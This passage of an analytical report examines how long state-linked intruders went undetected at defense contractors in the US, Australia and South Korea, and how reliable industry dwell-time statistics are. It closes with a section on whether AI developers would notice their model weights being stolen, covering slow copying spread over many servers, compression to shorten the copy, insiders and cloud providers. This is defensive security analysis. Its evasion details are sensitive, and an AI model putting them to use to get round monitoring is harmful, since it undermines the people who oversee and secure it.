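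If there were two groups, the organization had two dwell times, and the groups may have been discovered separately. Responders who found the web shells could have removed them, dated the intrusion to March and ended their investigation while the January group kept using its stolen accounts. They could also have found the January group and missed the web shells. A single dwell time for such a victim is normally that of the earliest intruder, which may be a poor guide to how quickly defenders could have found the others.

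Investigators could date the entry to January only because the organization had kept at least some of its email logs for more than nine months. If it had kept them for the usual ninety days, investigators might have dated the break-in to August, when the uploads peaked. The evidence was in the organization's own files, but nobody seems to have acted on it until the autumn.

### What CISA left out

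CISA describes how the intruders got in as "unknown". They reached the email server in mid-January and were using an administrator's account within hours. They may have stolen the account's password on that server, or already had it from an earlier theft on the same network or somewhere else. If they were already elsewhere on the network before then, every figure in the table's first column is too low.

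The advisory also doesn't say who first detected the intrusion. CISA and the private company identified the state-linked activity during the response, so something else must have prompted the organization to bring them in, perhaps an employee noticing an odd login or a call from the FBI. CISA thanks Mandiant for its contributions but doesn't say whether Mandiant was the company the victim hired, or whether it found the intrusion. CISA's involvement doesn't show that an outsider found the intruder, since a victim can ask for help after finding one itself. Because the discoverer is unknown, this case can't be included in a tally of who finds state intruders.

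CISA does not name a state either. It calls the intruders advanced persistent threat actors, and The CyberWire's *CISA Alert AA22-277A* points out that this label doesn't always mean a state. The web shells were of the China Chopper type, like those in Adelaide, and are equally weak evidence of who was responsible.

### The indictments of March 2025

Criminal charges might fill such gaps, since prosecutors have to allege dates. On 5 March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Prosecutors alleged that most worked for or with a hacking company called i-Soon, but that two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, stole data from American defense contractors, among many other victims. Both men were still at large when the charges were announced.

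The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, the indictment that charges the two men together, covers June 2018 to November 2020 and seven unnamed victims, three of which worked on defense or for the government. It does not mention the organization that CISA helped, and all the break-ins it alleges happened before 2021.

| Victim | Alleged access | Days | Alleged sale of its data, or of access to it |
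|---|---|---|---|
| A: defense technology company, over 400 employees | 17 to 27 June 2019 | 10 | From 16 January 2020 |
| F: engineering and research contractor | 13 April to 18 May 2020 | 35 | None alleged |
| G: defense policy think tank | 14 February to 18 March 2020 | 33 | From 4 July 2019 |

These periods are best read as minimum dwell times, because they cover only the dates that prosecutors chose to charge. Zhou allegedly began selling Victim G's data, or access to it, seven months before the charged intrusion starts. Unless that is a drafting error, somebody was inside the think tank by July 2019. At Victim A, the sales began almost seven months after the last charged connection. If Zhou was selling access as well as files, the intruders still had a way in long after June 2019.

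The indictment doesn't specify when or how any victim learned of its intruder. Prosecutors need to prove that the defendants broke in, and how the victim found out is usually irrelevant to that. The indictment dates individual connections to the day, which suggests that investigators had good records from the rented servers, the victims' networks or both. Those records could show when the government first knew about each victim, but the indictment doesn't include that information.

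The money-laundering charge lists about $466 in bitcoin payments, made between June and October 2019 to rent servers. At that price, an intruder can replace a server whenever defenders block its address, so a rule that flags any login from a rented server should stay useful longer than a list of known bad addresses. The two men also allegedly sold access to networks as well as stolen files. Such sales could let several groups into the same victim's network without their working together, though there is no evidence that this happened to the organization in CISA's advisory.

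Of the March 2025 announcements, *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), from the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), comes closest to explaining how the intrusions were discovered. It reports that NCIS's cyber office received notice in July 2021 of an intrusion at an aerospace technology company with defense contracts. The company let agents copy its affected servers. Investigators then found that hackers had targeted other cleared contractors, whose Navy contracts were worth over $710 million in total. NCIS judged that people linked to the Chinese government had probably carried out some of the intrusions.

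One contractor's servers led investigators to other contractors, as often happens in FBI cases. NCIS doesn't say who notified it, when the intruder got in, whether the aerospace company already knew, or whether the other contractors had noticed anything before an agent called. The notice came about four months before CISA began its response, and no published source connects the two cases.

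## South Korean defense firms, 2022–2024: found by the police

On 23 April 2024 South Korea's National Police Agency announced that three North Korean hacking groups had broken into about ten of the country's defense firms and stolen technical data. Some of the firms did not know they had been hacked until the police contacted them. The police identified the hacked firms by pooling what several agencies knew about North Korean methods, whereas the NCIS agents in the American case started from one hacked aerospace company and followed its servers to other victims. The Korean police also spent a month inspecting firms with the intelligence service and the arms procurement agency.

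The official account is a Korean National Police Agency press release, *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024). According to its title, a joint special inspection uncovered the attacks. The release describes one intrusion by each group without naming any firm or weapon. Officials told reporters more that day, and the press reports differ on several points. The most confusing is a figure of 83 firms, which does not appear in the press release.

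### From threat data to a list of victims

According to the press release, the police learned the hackers' methods by exchanging threat information with the National Cyber Crisis Management Group. This is apparently the team of spy agency and private experts described in Kim's Reuters article, *North Korea hacking teams hack South Korea defence contractors*. The police were tracing the general course of North Korean operations when they realized, from their own intelligence and the shared data, that about ten firms had intruders, according to the Asia Business Daily's *About 10 Defense Companies Hacked*.

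The police relied on the network addresses behind the attacks, how the hackers built relay servers to hide behind, and malware that included NukeSped and Tiger RAT. They also had partial access to the overseas cloud servers where the hackers put stolen files. Investigators can use such files to identify victims whose own logs are gone.

The inspections ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024. Inspectors blocked foreign network addresses and separated firms' internal networks from the internet, according to KED Global's *N.Korean hackers attack South’s arms makers for tech data* (2024). The text of the press release presents the visits as protection for victims during the investigation, although its title suggests that the visits uncovered the intrusions. The police probably knew of most of the victims before the first visit. Nobody has said how many more the visits found, if any.

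The police did not need any firm to notice or report an intrusion. The FBI also calls firms that have noticed nothing, as it presumably did with many of the 16 military transport contractors it warned, but it handled each warning as a separate case, while the Korean agencies searched a whole industry. They had done something similar for shipbuilders the previous autumn. According to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers have stolen technical data*, the National Intelligence Service detected several attempts to hack large shipbuilders in August and September 2023, some through the shipbuilders' IT subcontractors, and warned the industry that October.

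It is unclear how many of the ten firms did not know they had been hacked. KED Global writes that none of them knew, and *3 NK hacking groups execute concerted attack*, a wire report in The Korea Times, implies the same. In their press release, the police say only that "some" did not know. The police wording is the safest to follow, since they had good reason to claim more if they could.

The rest may have known and kept quiet. *N. Korean hacker group Andariel steals S. Korean defense secrets* (Lee, 2023) describes an earlier case in which some companies did so. Police in Seoul found that one of the three groups had taken about 1.2 terabytes from dozens of companies and institutions, including data on anti-aircraft lasers. Many victims had not noticed, and others had hidden the theft because they feared for their reputations. In April 2024 an official said that no firm was being investigated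 for negligence and that being hacked was not enough to start an investigation. That gives firms a little less reason to hide an intrusion, though the procurement agency can still apply its own rules.

### One intrusion by each group

The police gave starting dates for all three intrusions but an end date for only one. They did not say when they contacted each firm, so the last column of the table assumes that each firm first learned of its intrusion during the inspections. The true figure is lower if the police contacted the firm earlier, and higher if the hackers got in before the stated month.

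| Group | Victim | Dates given | Way in | Days from first access to notice, if inspectors told the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | A defense company | From November 2022 | A test port left open between two networks | 411 to 472 |
| Andariel | A subcontractor, and others | From about October 2022 | The account of a maintenance company | 441 to 503 |
| Kimsuky | A subcontractor | April to July 2023 | A flaw in the email server | 260 to 321 |

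Lazarus attacked a company that kept its internal network separate from the one connected to the internet, as security advisers recommend, with a linking system to pass data between them. The hackers infected a server on the outer network, then entered the internal network through a port on the linking system that someone had opened for testing. They took control of the internal network, collected files from its computers, including the development team's, and sent them to a cloud server abroad. The police confirmed data losses from six computers.

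Reuters reports instead that the company temporarily switched off the program protecting its internal network for a test, which would make the lapse brief and a matter of bad luck. The police blame poor management of the linking system, and a forgotten port can stay open for months. In both accounts, data left a network that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. Any large transfer from it to a foreign server was therefore suspicious, and much easier to detect than the OneDrive uploads at the American defense organization.

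Andariel got in through a company that maintained defense subcontractors' servers remotely. Some of its employees used the same username and password for work and for personal email on Korean services such as Naver and Kakao. The hackers stole the personal logins and used them to get into the company's email and take its contents. They then used the maintenance company's account to install malicious software on the servers of a subcontractor "and others", and stole the defense technology stored there. The police don't say how much the hackers took.

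The subcontractor would have had trouble spotting this, because the maintenance company logged in from outside as part of its normal work. But once investigators know that hackers have a maintenance company's account, they can ask the company for its customer list and check each customer. *A Method of Building Vulnerability Management System in Defense Industry Companies* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar attack in late 2022, when North Korean hackers broke into a maintenance company to reach an institute that researched ship technology.

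Between April and July 2023, Kimsuky took technical data through a flaw in a subcontractor's email server that let anyone on the internet download large attachments without logging in. The hackers did not need to install anything or steal a password, so they may never have been inside the network in the usual sense. Inspectors looking for malicious software on the firm's computers would have found nothing. The evidence would have been in the server's download records, if the firm had kept them, or on the hackers' own machines.

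The dates are estimates. An official told The Asia Business Daily that investigators had worked out the period of each theft from what they could confirm on the foreign cloud servers. They could not date the whole campaign because communication logs had expired and the hackers had deleted traces. If the starting dates come from the stolen files, they mark the first theft the police could see, and the hackers may have broken in earlier.

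### What the 83 firms are

News reports use the figure 83 in at least three ways. KED Global writes that the hackers attacked 83 contractors and took data from about ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Target Dozens of Defense Companies* reports that they targeted "as many as" 83, and Antoniuk's *Familiar North Korean groups cited in cyberattacks against South Korean defense firms* reports that they infiltrated the networks of 83. Both articles credit local media. The Asia Business Daily, in the fullest English account of the police findings, writes that the country has 83 defense companies in total and that hackers got into about ten of them.

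The Asia Business Daily is almost certainly right. The industry association counted 84 defense companies in January 2024, according to Statista's *Number of defense contractors in South Korea in 2024, by sector* (2024). The list could easily have changed by one company between counts, and it would be odd for the police to leave out of their press release that hackers had attacked nearly every company on it. The release also doesn't say how many of the 83 companies inspectors visited.

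Lee reports that in the earlier Seoul case, hackers connected to South Korean companies 83 times from one district of Pyongyang. This figure counts connections, and its match with the other 83 is presumably a coincidence.

The share of the industry that hackers got into is unknown, because nobody has published the number of firms in which the police could have found intruders. The 83 firms don't support an estimate of about 12 percent. Two of the three victims the police described were subcontractors, which probably don't belong to the 83, and the association, KDIA, represents more than 600 defense and security companies.

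Several outlets made a similar mistake with the campaign's dates, reporting that it ran from October 2022 to July 2023. Those are the earliest start and the only stated end among the three examples. The police said the attacks had begun at least a year and a half before their statement and had continued until shortly before it.

### What such a search can find

Lockheed Martin checked new emails for traces it had found in earlier ones. A government searching for known attackers uses a similar method, but it can compare traces from every victim it knows about, so a firm with one IT employee benefits from what the agencies learned at all the others.

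Investigators who search for North Korean programs and addresses will find North Korean hackers, so the results provide very little evidence about whether Chinese or Russian intruders were in the same networks. Like Lockheed's method, this search also misses an intruder who has replaced all his tools and servers.

The police judged the intruders to be North Korean from the same IP addresses, relay servers and malicious programs that had helped to find them. Some of the addresses were in Shenyang, in northeastern China, and matched ones used in a 2014 attack on South Korea's nuclear power operator. An address can change hands in eight years, so the match alone would be weak evidence. Combined with the programs and relay servers, it is stronger evidence than the single common tool found in Adelaide. North Korea denies hacking anyone.

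The police also called this the first confirmed joint attack by the three groups and suspected that Kim Jong Un had ordered it. Their published findings show that the groups targeted the same industry at about the same time, which is compatible with an order from above but also with each group seeking weapons data independently. Kimsuky had reportedly tried to get into the country's main aircraft maker before, so defense was not a new target for it.

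Inspectors who visit a firm can find weaknesses that comparing traces cannot reveal, such as an open test port or an email server that lets outsiders download attachments. They can fix these weaknesses without knowing who has used them. South Korean defense companies must check their systems for weaknesses every six months but often lack the skilled staff and money, according to Choi and colleagues at the state agency for defense quality. The procurement agency has therefore paid for a yearly check since 2021, spending a total of about 8 billion won (roughly $6 million) by 2024.

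The yearly checks had already begun when Lazarus and Andariel got in. Whether the victims had received one is not public, but the checks look for weaknesses, not intruders. A check compares a server's settings with a list (82 items for one Windows server, in the guide that Choi and colleagues cite), so a server can pass even when a hacker already controls it with a valid account.

The government regularly surveys the security of defense companies but not of their subcontractors, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korean defense companies lacking cyber security workforce* (2024). The article reports procurement agency data that the lawmaker Lim Jong-deuk had obtained.

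Reported leaks at contractors rose from six in all of 2023 to 19 in the first eight months of 2024. The 2024 count may include thefts from 2022 and 2023 that came to light during the inspections in early 2024, so the rise may not reflect a sudden wave of theft. If so, hackers were active in 2023 but went unnoticed. Some leaks could not be traced to a source.

### Findings since the announcement

On 25 July, three months after the announcement, South Korea's police and intelligence service joined American and British agencies in issuing an advisory on North Korean espionage (CISA, 2024). Such advisories let firms search their own networks for known traces of the hackers without waiting for an inspector, but the hackers can also read them and replace whatever the agencies have listed.

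Kimsuky has changed its tools. SC Media's *North Korean hackers Kimsuky target South Korea with new malware variants* describes attacks on South Korean military and corporate targets in March and April 2026 that used new programs and altered versions of old ones. The group also controlled infected machines through legitimate services, including a feature of Microsoft's code editor and a tunneling service from Cloudflare. Like the OneDrive uploads, this traffic would not have looked unusual from its address alone.

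According to the intelligence service's report on 2025, summarized in The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's crypto theft hits record W2tr*, North Korean hackers broadened their attacks to the defense, IT and software supply chains. Andariel again got in through an IT maintenance company, this time to reach critical infrastructure networks, where it took control of more than 20 servers and stole blueprints. The summary doesn't cover whether defense firms were among the victims, how long the hackers stayed or who noticed them.

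In the same year, hackers exploited flaws in three Korean document management products to create administrator accounts and steal files, up to 2.6 million of them through one product. When companies share a product, investigators can also search the industry by checking every customer for administrator accounts that nobody there remembers creating. This would work even if the hackers used new programs and addresses.

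## What the cases share, and what wider statistics add

The South Korean police published the months in which three intrusions began, but not the dates on which the firms learned of them. The other cases have similar gaps, which the table marks as "not published".

| Case | First access | First notice | Dwell time | Discovery route | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ North America | Not published | December 2007 | Not published | Navy investigators | Chinese military; probable |
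| Lockheed Martin | Not published, but after 3 March 2011 | About 21 May 2011 | Not published; at most 79 days | Its own staff | China suspected; evidence not public |
| US military transport contractors | Not published | Not published | Not published | Mostly the FBI, at the 16 firms it warned | China, according to officials |
| Adelaide subcontractor | Mid-July 2016 or earlier | Start of November 2016 | About 109 days | A partner organization, through an Australian agency | None; officials left open a state, criminals or a rival firm |
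| US defense organization | Mid-January 2021 or earlier | November 2021 or earlier | 290 to 319 days if it learned in November | Not published | Advanced groups; no country named |
| South Korean firms (three examples) | October 2022 to April 2023 | By February 2024 | 260 to 503 days if inspectors told them | Police, for at least some firms | North Korea; fairly firm |

Only the Adelaide row has published start and end dates, and even that intruder may have got in before mid-July, so an average of the dwell-time column would mean very little.

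The ways the intrusions were discovered are easier to compare. Outsiders were the first to report the intrusions at QinetiQ, in Adelaide, at some of the Korean firms and probably at most of the 16 American transport contractors. Lockheed is the only named firm that caught its intruder itself.

### Why Lockheed noticed

The intruders at Lockheed, QinetiQ, Adelaide and the American defense organization all used valid logins at some point. Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2012, the security company's summary of its 2011 investigations, reports that attackers used valid credentials in every case but left malicious software on only 54 percent of the computers they got into. At one high-technology defense firm, Mandiant found 102 compromised machines among 6,000, and 46 of them held no such software, so even a perfect virus scanner would have missed them.

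Lockheed could tell its intruder from the employee he was impersonating because its systems kept refusing him access to files outside the partner's work. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* (2026), Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google, recommends the same approach for firms that can't follow up every alert. He argues that they should check logins strictly and keep identities separate, because an attacker then has to do things that are suspicious in themselves.

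Money alone doesn't explain the difference. QinetiQ hired at least three security companies, and the Navy and NASA warned it about its own computers, while RSA could tell Lockheed only that RSA's login tokens might be weaker. Other victims had visible signs too, such as the server crash in Adelaide and the printer account that read webmail at the American defense organization, but nobody seems to have had both the time and the duty to investigate them.

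Lockheed is only one firm, and the account comes from Lockheed itself. Catching one intruder in 2011 also doesn't show that the company had no others.

### How Mandiant makes its yearly figures

Mandiant has published statistics on dwell time and discovery for more than a decade. It measures dwell time as the number of days from the earliest evidence of the attacker to detection, and reports the median across the intrusions it investigates.

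The table draws on several editions of M-Trends. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report* (2021), and the figure for 2021 comes from Hurley's *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand* (2022). Kutscher's *M-Trends 2024* (2024) gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and Mandiant gives those for the table's last two years.

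| Period of the investigations | Median dwell time (days) | Found by the victim | Told by someone else, including the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% | 94% |
| 2019 | 56 | | |
| 2020 | 24 | | |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 | | |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% | 48% |

The last column combines two groups that Mandiant now reports separately. For 2025, outsiders such as police or customers told the victim in 34 percent of cases, and the attackers did so in 14 percent. Earlier editions divided all cases into only two groups, and according to SecurityWeek, one of those editions counted an extortion note as an "external" notification. Comparing 34 percent with the 94 percent of 2011 would therefore overstate the improvement, and the combined 48 percent is the fairer figure to use.

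The 416 days may also measure something slightly different from the later medians. Mandiant describes the figure as the time attackers were present "before detection", but the question printed with the chart is about the time until Mandiant's involvement. If the FBI warned a firm in March and the firm hired Mandiant in June, the second definition would add three months. The difference is too small to explain a fall from 416 days to 14.

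A bigger problem is that Mandiant's clients changed, so the earliest and latest figures in the table cover different kinds of victims and attackers. In 2011 Mandiant concentrated on criminal cases and economic espionage, and aerospace and defense firms made up 18 percent of the targets it listed for advanced attackers, second only to communications. For 2023 Kutscher lists the six industries where Mandiant worked most often, from financial services at 17.3 percent down to government at 8.1 percent. Defense is not among them, though some defense firms may be counted under other headings.

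### What ransomware does to the median

Ransomware gangs lock up files and demand payment, which reveals the intrusion and ends its dwell time. SecurityWeek's figures for ransomware dwell time in the earlier edition are four days in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and nine days in Asia and the Pacific. These cases pull down the median for the year.

Suppose that in one year a security company investigates five spies who stayed hidden for 40, 90, 122, 200 and 400 days. The median is 122 days. If the company also investigates four ransomware cases that lasted four days each, the median of the nine cases is 40 days. With two more such ransomware cases, the median falls to four days, although the company has found no spy any faster.

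Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2023, when ransomware rose from 18 to 23 percent of Mandiant's cases (SiliconANGLE, 2024). This probably drove the fall in median dwell time from 16 days to 10. Kutscher acknowledged that ransomware helps to reduce dwell time but still called the result "a big win for defenders". That may be true, but we can't tell from the median.

In Mandiant's figures for 2025, the median time intruders went undetected was 122 days for cyber espionage and 14 days overall. It was also 122 days for cases of North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Four months is ample time for an intruder, since Kutscher said Mandiant's own testers need an average of five to seven days to reach their goals in a client's network. The Adelaide intruder's 109 days was close to the espionage median, and the estimates for the South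 Korean firms and the American defense organization were at least twice as long.

Ransomware has much less effect on the discovery figures. In 2025 the attackers announced themselves in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases and 14 percent of all cases, so ransomware can't have been more than about 32 percent of all cases. Depending on ransomware's actual share, victims found the intrusion themselves in 52 to 57 percent of the remaining cases, and outsiders told them in 34 to 43 percent.

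That range covers everything except ransomware, including other kinds of theft and the fake employees, so it isn't a figure for espionage. Mandiant's executive edition gives a separate discovery split for ransomware and none for spies. The overall 34 percent would allow a very high one. If espionage were 16 percent of the cases and outsiders found four-fifths of those, they would contribute only 13 of the 34 points. (Sixteen percent is the actual share of espionage among the groups Mandiant observed, which need not match their share of the cases.)

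### BRICKSTORM

The longest average dwell time in Mandiant's recent reporting is 393 days, for intrusions that used the hidden-access program BRICKSTORM. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) attribute the activity to a group they call UNC5221 and closely related groups, all suspected of links to China. The victims they name by industry are mainly law firms, technology companies and businesses that provide software or services to others. The paper doesn't mention defense contractors.

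The intruders often moved from remote-access devices and similar equipment to the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one physical machine. An intruder who controls such a server can copy the virtual machine that holds everyone's passwords, take out the password file and delete the copy. The security software on the copy never runs because the intruder never switches the copy on. Yoder and colleagues print the log of one such theft, in which 28 minutes passed between the start of the copying and the deletion.

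They also found no web address or copy of the program that the intruders had used against more than one victim. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told reporters that the group never reused a server's network address in another attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An agency that finds one of these servers therefore learns about only one victim.

After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a version of the program set to stay silent until a date months ahead. In several cases they had removed the program from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

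The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is a mean, while the yearly figures are medians, and a few very long stays can raise a mean considerably. For example, nine intrusions of 200 days and one of 2,130 days average 393. So the figure can't show that BRICKSTORM's intruders stayed three times as long as the typical spy (a median of 122 days). It also covers only one program, which its users chose for its stealth, so it would be a poor estimate for state intruders in general.

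In many of the cases, the intruder had stayed longer than the victim kept its logs, which was usually 90 days, and Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruder got in. They mention two sources that last longer. Backups can preserve the intruder's program, and Windows servers keep a separate record of who connected to them, which often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. Such evidence may explain how investigators could measure stays longer than 90 days.

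Some victims discovered BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for patterns that identify the program. Mandiant published such patterns and a free scanner. It isn't obvious whether discovery statistics should count these cases as internal, because the victims' own staff found the evidence but used an outsider's description of what to look for. Some of the 52 percent of victims who detected their intruder themselves in 2025 may have had similar help.

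### No separate figure for defense firms

Mandiant doesn't appear to publish figures for defense firms alone on how long intruders stayed hidden or who discovered them. Its owner, Google, issued a long report on threats to the defense industry in February 2026, but the published summaries of it contain neither figure. The Hacker News (2026) lists more than a dozen hacking groups, the programs they used and the kinds of organization they attacked. It describes four themes: attacks on makers of the technology used in Ukraine, approaches to employees, Chinese groups' use of network devices to get in, and breaches of manufacturers in the supply chain.

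Dwell time is harder to define when intruders target employees directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* includes examples of false recruitment websites and attacks on workers' personal email. A spy who reads an engineer's private mailbox for a year may learn a lot about a weapon without ever entering the employer's network. The firm has no logs of this and no dwell time to report, and its staff could miss it without making any mistakes.

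Chinese groups also send traffic through networks of hijacked home and business devices when they examine defense firms from outside, so a login may seem to come from an ordinary household near the firm. This makes it less effective to look for logins from unfamiliar places, a check that would have helped the American defense organization in 2021.

Since Google published its defense report, unusually complete dates have emerged for an intrusion by one of the groups it covers, though the victim was a medical research institution. Google Cloud dates the break-in to September 2023 and describes activity through November 2025, when, according to CyberScoop, the intrusion was discovered. The intruders stayed between 763 and 821 days, about twice the BRICKSTORM average. They waited three months before installing their main program, which recorded passwords for more than a year and survived software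 updates. A Google engineer told CyberScoop that the company did not know the full extent of the campaign.

Single cases like this can show that a two-year stay is possible. The best published figure for a typical stay is the 122-day median for espionage, which covers all industries.

### Whose intrusions get counted

Mandiant counts only the intrusions that its clients hire it to investigate, so its figures leave out intruders whom the victim never learned of. Some clients hired it after a warning from the government. One was an electronics manufacturer that contacted Mandiant in early 2011. Investigators found that the attacker had been there for two years and had replaced his programs every six months. Another victim of the same attacker had been sending samples to its antivirus company, but each time the company updated its scanners to detect his tools, he changed them everywhere.

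Cases that begin this way push up both the share of victims told by outsiders and the dwell time. A company that spots an intruder on the first day and removes him with its own staff has little reason to hire an outside investigator, so it may never enter the statistics. Lockheed in 2011 might have been such a company. The 94 percent figure for 2011 therefore probably overstates how rarely firms detected intruders themselves.

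Small firms are probably missing as well. McNamara says the biggest mistake defense contractors still make about attackers is believing they are interested only in large companies. A government agency investigated the intrusion at the small Adelaide firm, and nobody would have done so without the partner's tip.

A company may look for intruders only because of an event unrelated to security, such as an acquisition. In 2011 Mandiant responded to a record number of intrusions discovered while one company was absorbing another. Most buyers found out only after connecting the two networks. A large European defense contractor called Mandiant a few months after buying a specialist service provider that had been told it was the victim of an attack. The intruder had taken more than 50,000 files. The contractor then began searching every company it bought, and late that year it found state-linked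 hackers at its next acquisition before joining the networks.

A burst of searching can also make the statistics look worse. If Mandiant publishes a way to find BRICKSTORM and twenty companies use it to find intruders who have been inside for a year, those twenty long stays enter that year's figures and can raise the median, even though defenders did better. Kutscher thinks the increase from 11 to 14 days in 2025 probably reflects attackers getting better at evading defenses. Better searching could also have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

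All of these biases concern detected intrusions. Neither Mandiant's data nor the six cases cover undetected ones, which matter more for dwell time because they include the longest stays.

### An example with a known answer

An invented example, in which the true dwell time is known, shows the size of this last effect. Suppose 1,000 intruders get into 1,000 firms on the same day, and each has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in any month it is still hidden. An intruder then stays hidden for 50 months on average (1 ÷ 0.02).

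In the first month the firms discover 20 intruders, and 980 remain. In the second month they discover 2 percent of the 980, and so on. After 24 months the share still hidden is 0.98 to the 24th power, or 0.616, so 616 intruders are still inside and the firms have found 384.

Anyone studying the subject at that point has only the 384 discovered cases. The 616 hidden intruders have already lasted 24 months and, since their monthly chance of discovery hasn't changed, will last another 50 on average, for a total of 74. The average for all 1,000 is 50 months, so the discovered intruders averaged (50 − 0.616 × 74) ÷ 0.384, or about 11.5 months.

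The record would show an average of less than a year when the true average is more than four years. All 384 dates could be accurate, because the error comes entirely from the missing cases.

Nor could the researcher work out the right answer from the observed average, because it hardly changes when the chance of discovery does.

| Chance of discovery each month | Still hidden after 24 months | Average stay of those found | True average stay |
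|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 10.1 months | 20 months |
| 2% | 62% | 11.5 months | 50 months |
| 1% | 79% | 12.0 months | 100 months |

Defenders in the top row are five times as good at finding intruders as those in the bottom row, but the two rows have almost the same averages in the third column, which depend mostly on how long people have been looking. If that period is between two and three years, any of the three rates could produce BRICKSTORM's average of about 13 months.

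The bias is smaller in some circumstances because real intrusions don't all start on one day. If the same number of intruders had broken in every month for several decades, this year's discoveries would include old and new intrusions in the right proportions, and their average duration would be the true 50 months. The bias is worst for a new campaign, or for a method that is becoming more common. BRICKSTORM may be both. The intrusions that Yoder and colleagues describe came to Mandiant from March 2025 onward, and Carmakal expected more victims to come forward over the following two years. Some of those will have had intruders for longer than anyone in the first group, so the average may well rise.

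The example is also too optimistic because it gives every intruder the same chance of discovery. In practice, a careless intruder may be easy to find, while another hides on a device that nobody checks and leaves when he has what he wants. Suppose half of all intruders face a 20 percent risk of discovery each month and the other half face none. After a few years, the firms will have found nearly all of the careless half, taking five months on average. They will see no new cases from these intrusions and could reasonably conclude that they had found everyone.

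## Whether an AI developer would see its model weights being copied

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. They are in one respect easier to guard than anything the six sets of victims had, because they are a few very large files that hardly anyone has a good reason to move out of a data center. A contractor's secrets are spread over thousands of drawings, emails and contracts, which employees send to customers and suppliers every day.

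Weights do move around inside the company, though. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI moved one research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

The loss is also more abrupt than with documents. A tenth of a firm's drawings is useful to an intruder, but a tenth of a model's weights won't run, and he has almost nothing until he copies the last part. A developer that interrupts the copying at 90 percent has lost very little, while one that discovers it a day after it ends can't get anything back. That developer can still protect its next model and warn the government about the stolen one, which will lose value as better models appear.

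For model weights, how long an intruder stays hidden matters less than whether the developer notices before the copy is complete. This also makes it risky to leave an intruder alone while working out what he has done, as Australian investigators did in Adelaide. Responders would first have to be sure that no large amount of data could leave the network.

### How long a terabyte takes

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, is one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A thief with more time can copy it more slowly. The table uses Mandiant's median stay for spies, 122 days, and its average for the BRICKSTORM program, 393 days. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size.

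| Time spent copying | Average rate | Data per day | Average rate if compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hours | 100 Mbit/s | All of it | 25 Mbit/s |
| 122 days | 0.76 Mbit/s | 8.2 GB | 0.19 Mbit/s |
| 393 days | 0.24 Mbit/s | 2.5 GB | 0.06 Mbit/s |

A single video stream can use more than 0.76 Mbit/s, so nobody would notice the slower transfers from their speed alone. They would still move a lot of data compared with the earlier cases. The Adelaide intruder took 8 GB of compressed data in all, and a thief on the 122-day schedule would have to send that much every day. At the QinetiQ raid's pace of about 80 megabytes a day, copying one terabyte would take 34 years.

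A developer can therefore catch slow copying by adding up outgoing traffic over weeks, as long as it combines the traffic from all its servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model that is 100 megabytes per server, which would look unremarkable on any one machine. Only the combined total would show the theft, and if the servers all send at once, the copying could be over before anyone reads that total.

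### Compression, insiders and a drive in a pocket

Compressing the weights shortens the time needed to copy them at a given transfer rate, which leaves the developer fewer days to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model in which the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any day. If the copy takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *T*.

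Suppose *p*, the daily chance of detection, is 1 percent. A copy that takes 122 days then succeeds 29 percent of the time, and one that takes 393 days succeeds 2 percent of the time. If the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size and sends them at the same rate, the 122-day copy takes 30.5 days and succeeds 74 percent of the time.

In this model, *p* stays the same however little the thief sends, so going slower always leaves him worse off. In practice a smaller flow is harder to see, so *p* should fall as he slows down, but nobody has measured how fast. If he compresses the weights, the stolen copy usually performs somewhat worse, and he has to do the compressing on the developer's machines, where somebody might notice.

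The calculation doesn't apply to an insider who carries the weights out. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and none of the data crosses the company's internet connection. The developer would have to catch the copying itself, either by keeping a record of who opened the files or by requiring at least two people to open them.

Developers run models on cloud companies' machines, so a developer might also fail to notice a cloud company copying its weights, which would not need to pass the developer's own monitors. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's policy, as the post quotes it,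 treated sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, as out of scope.

### Caps on outgoing data

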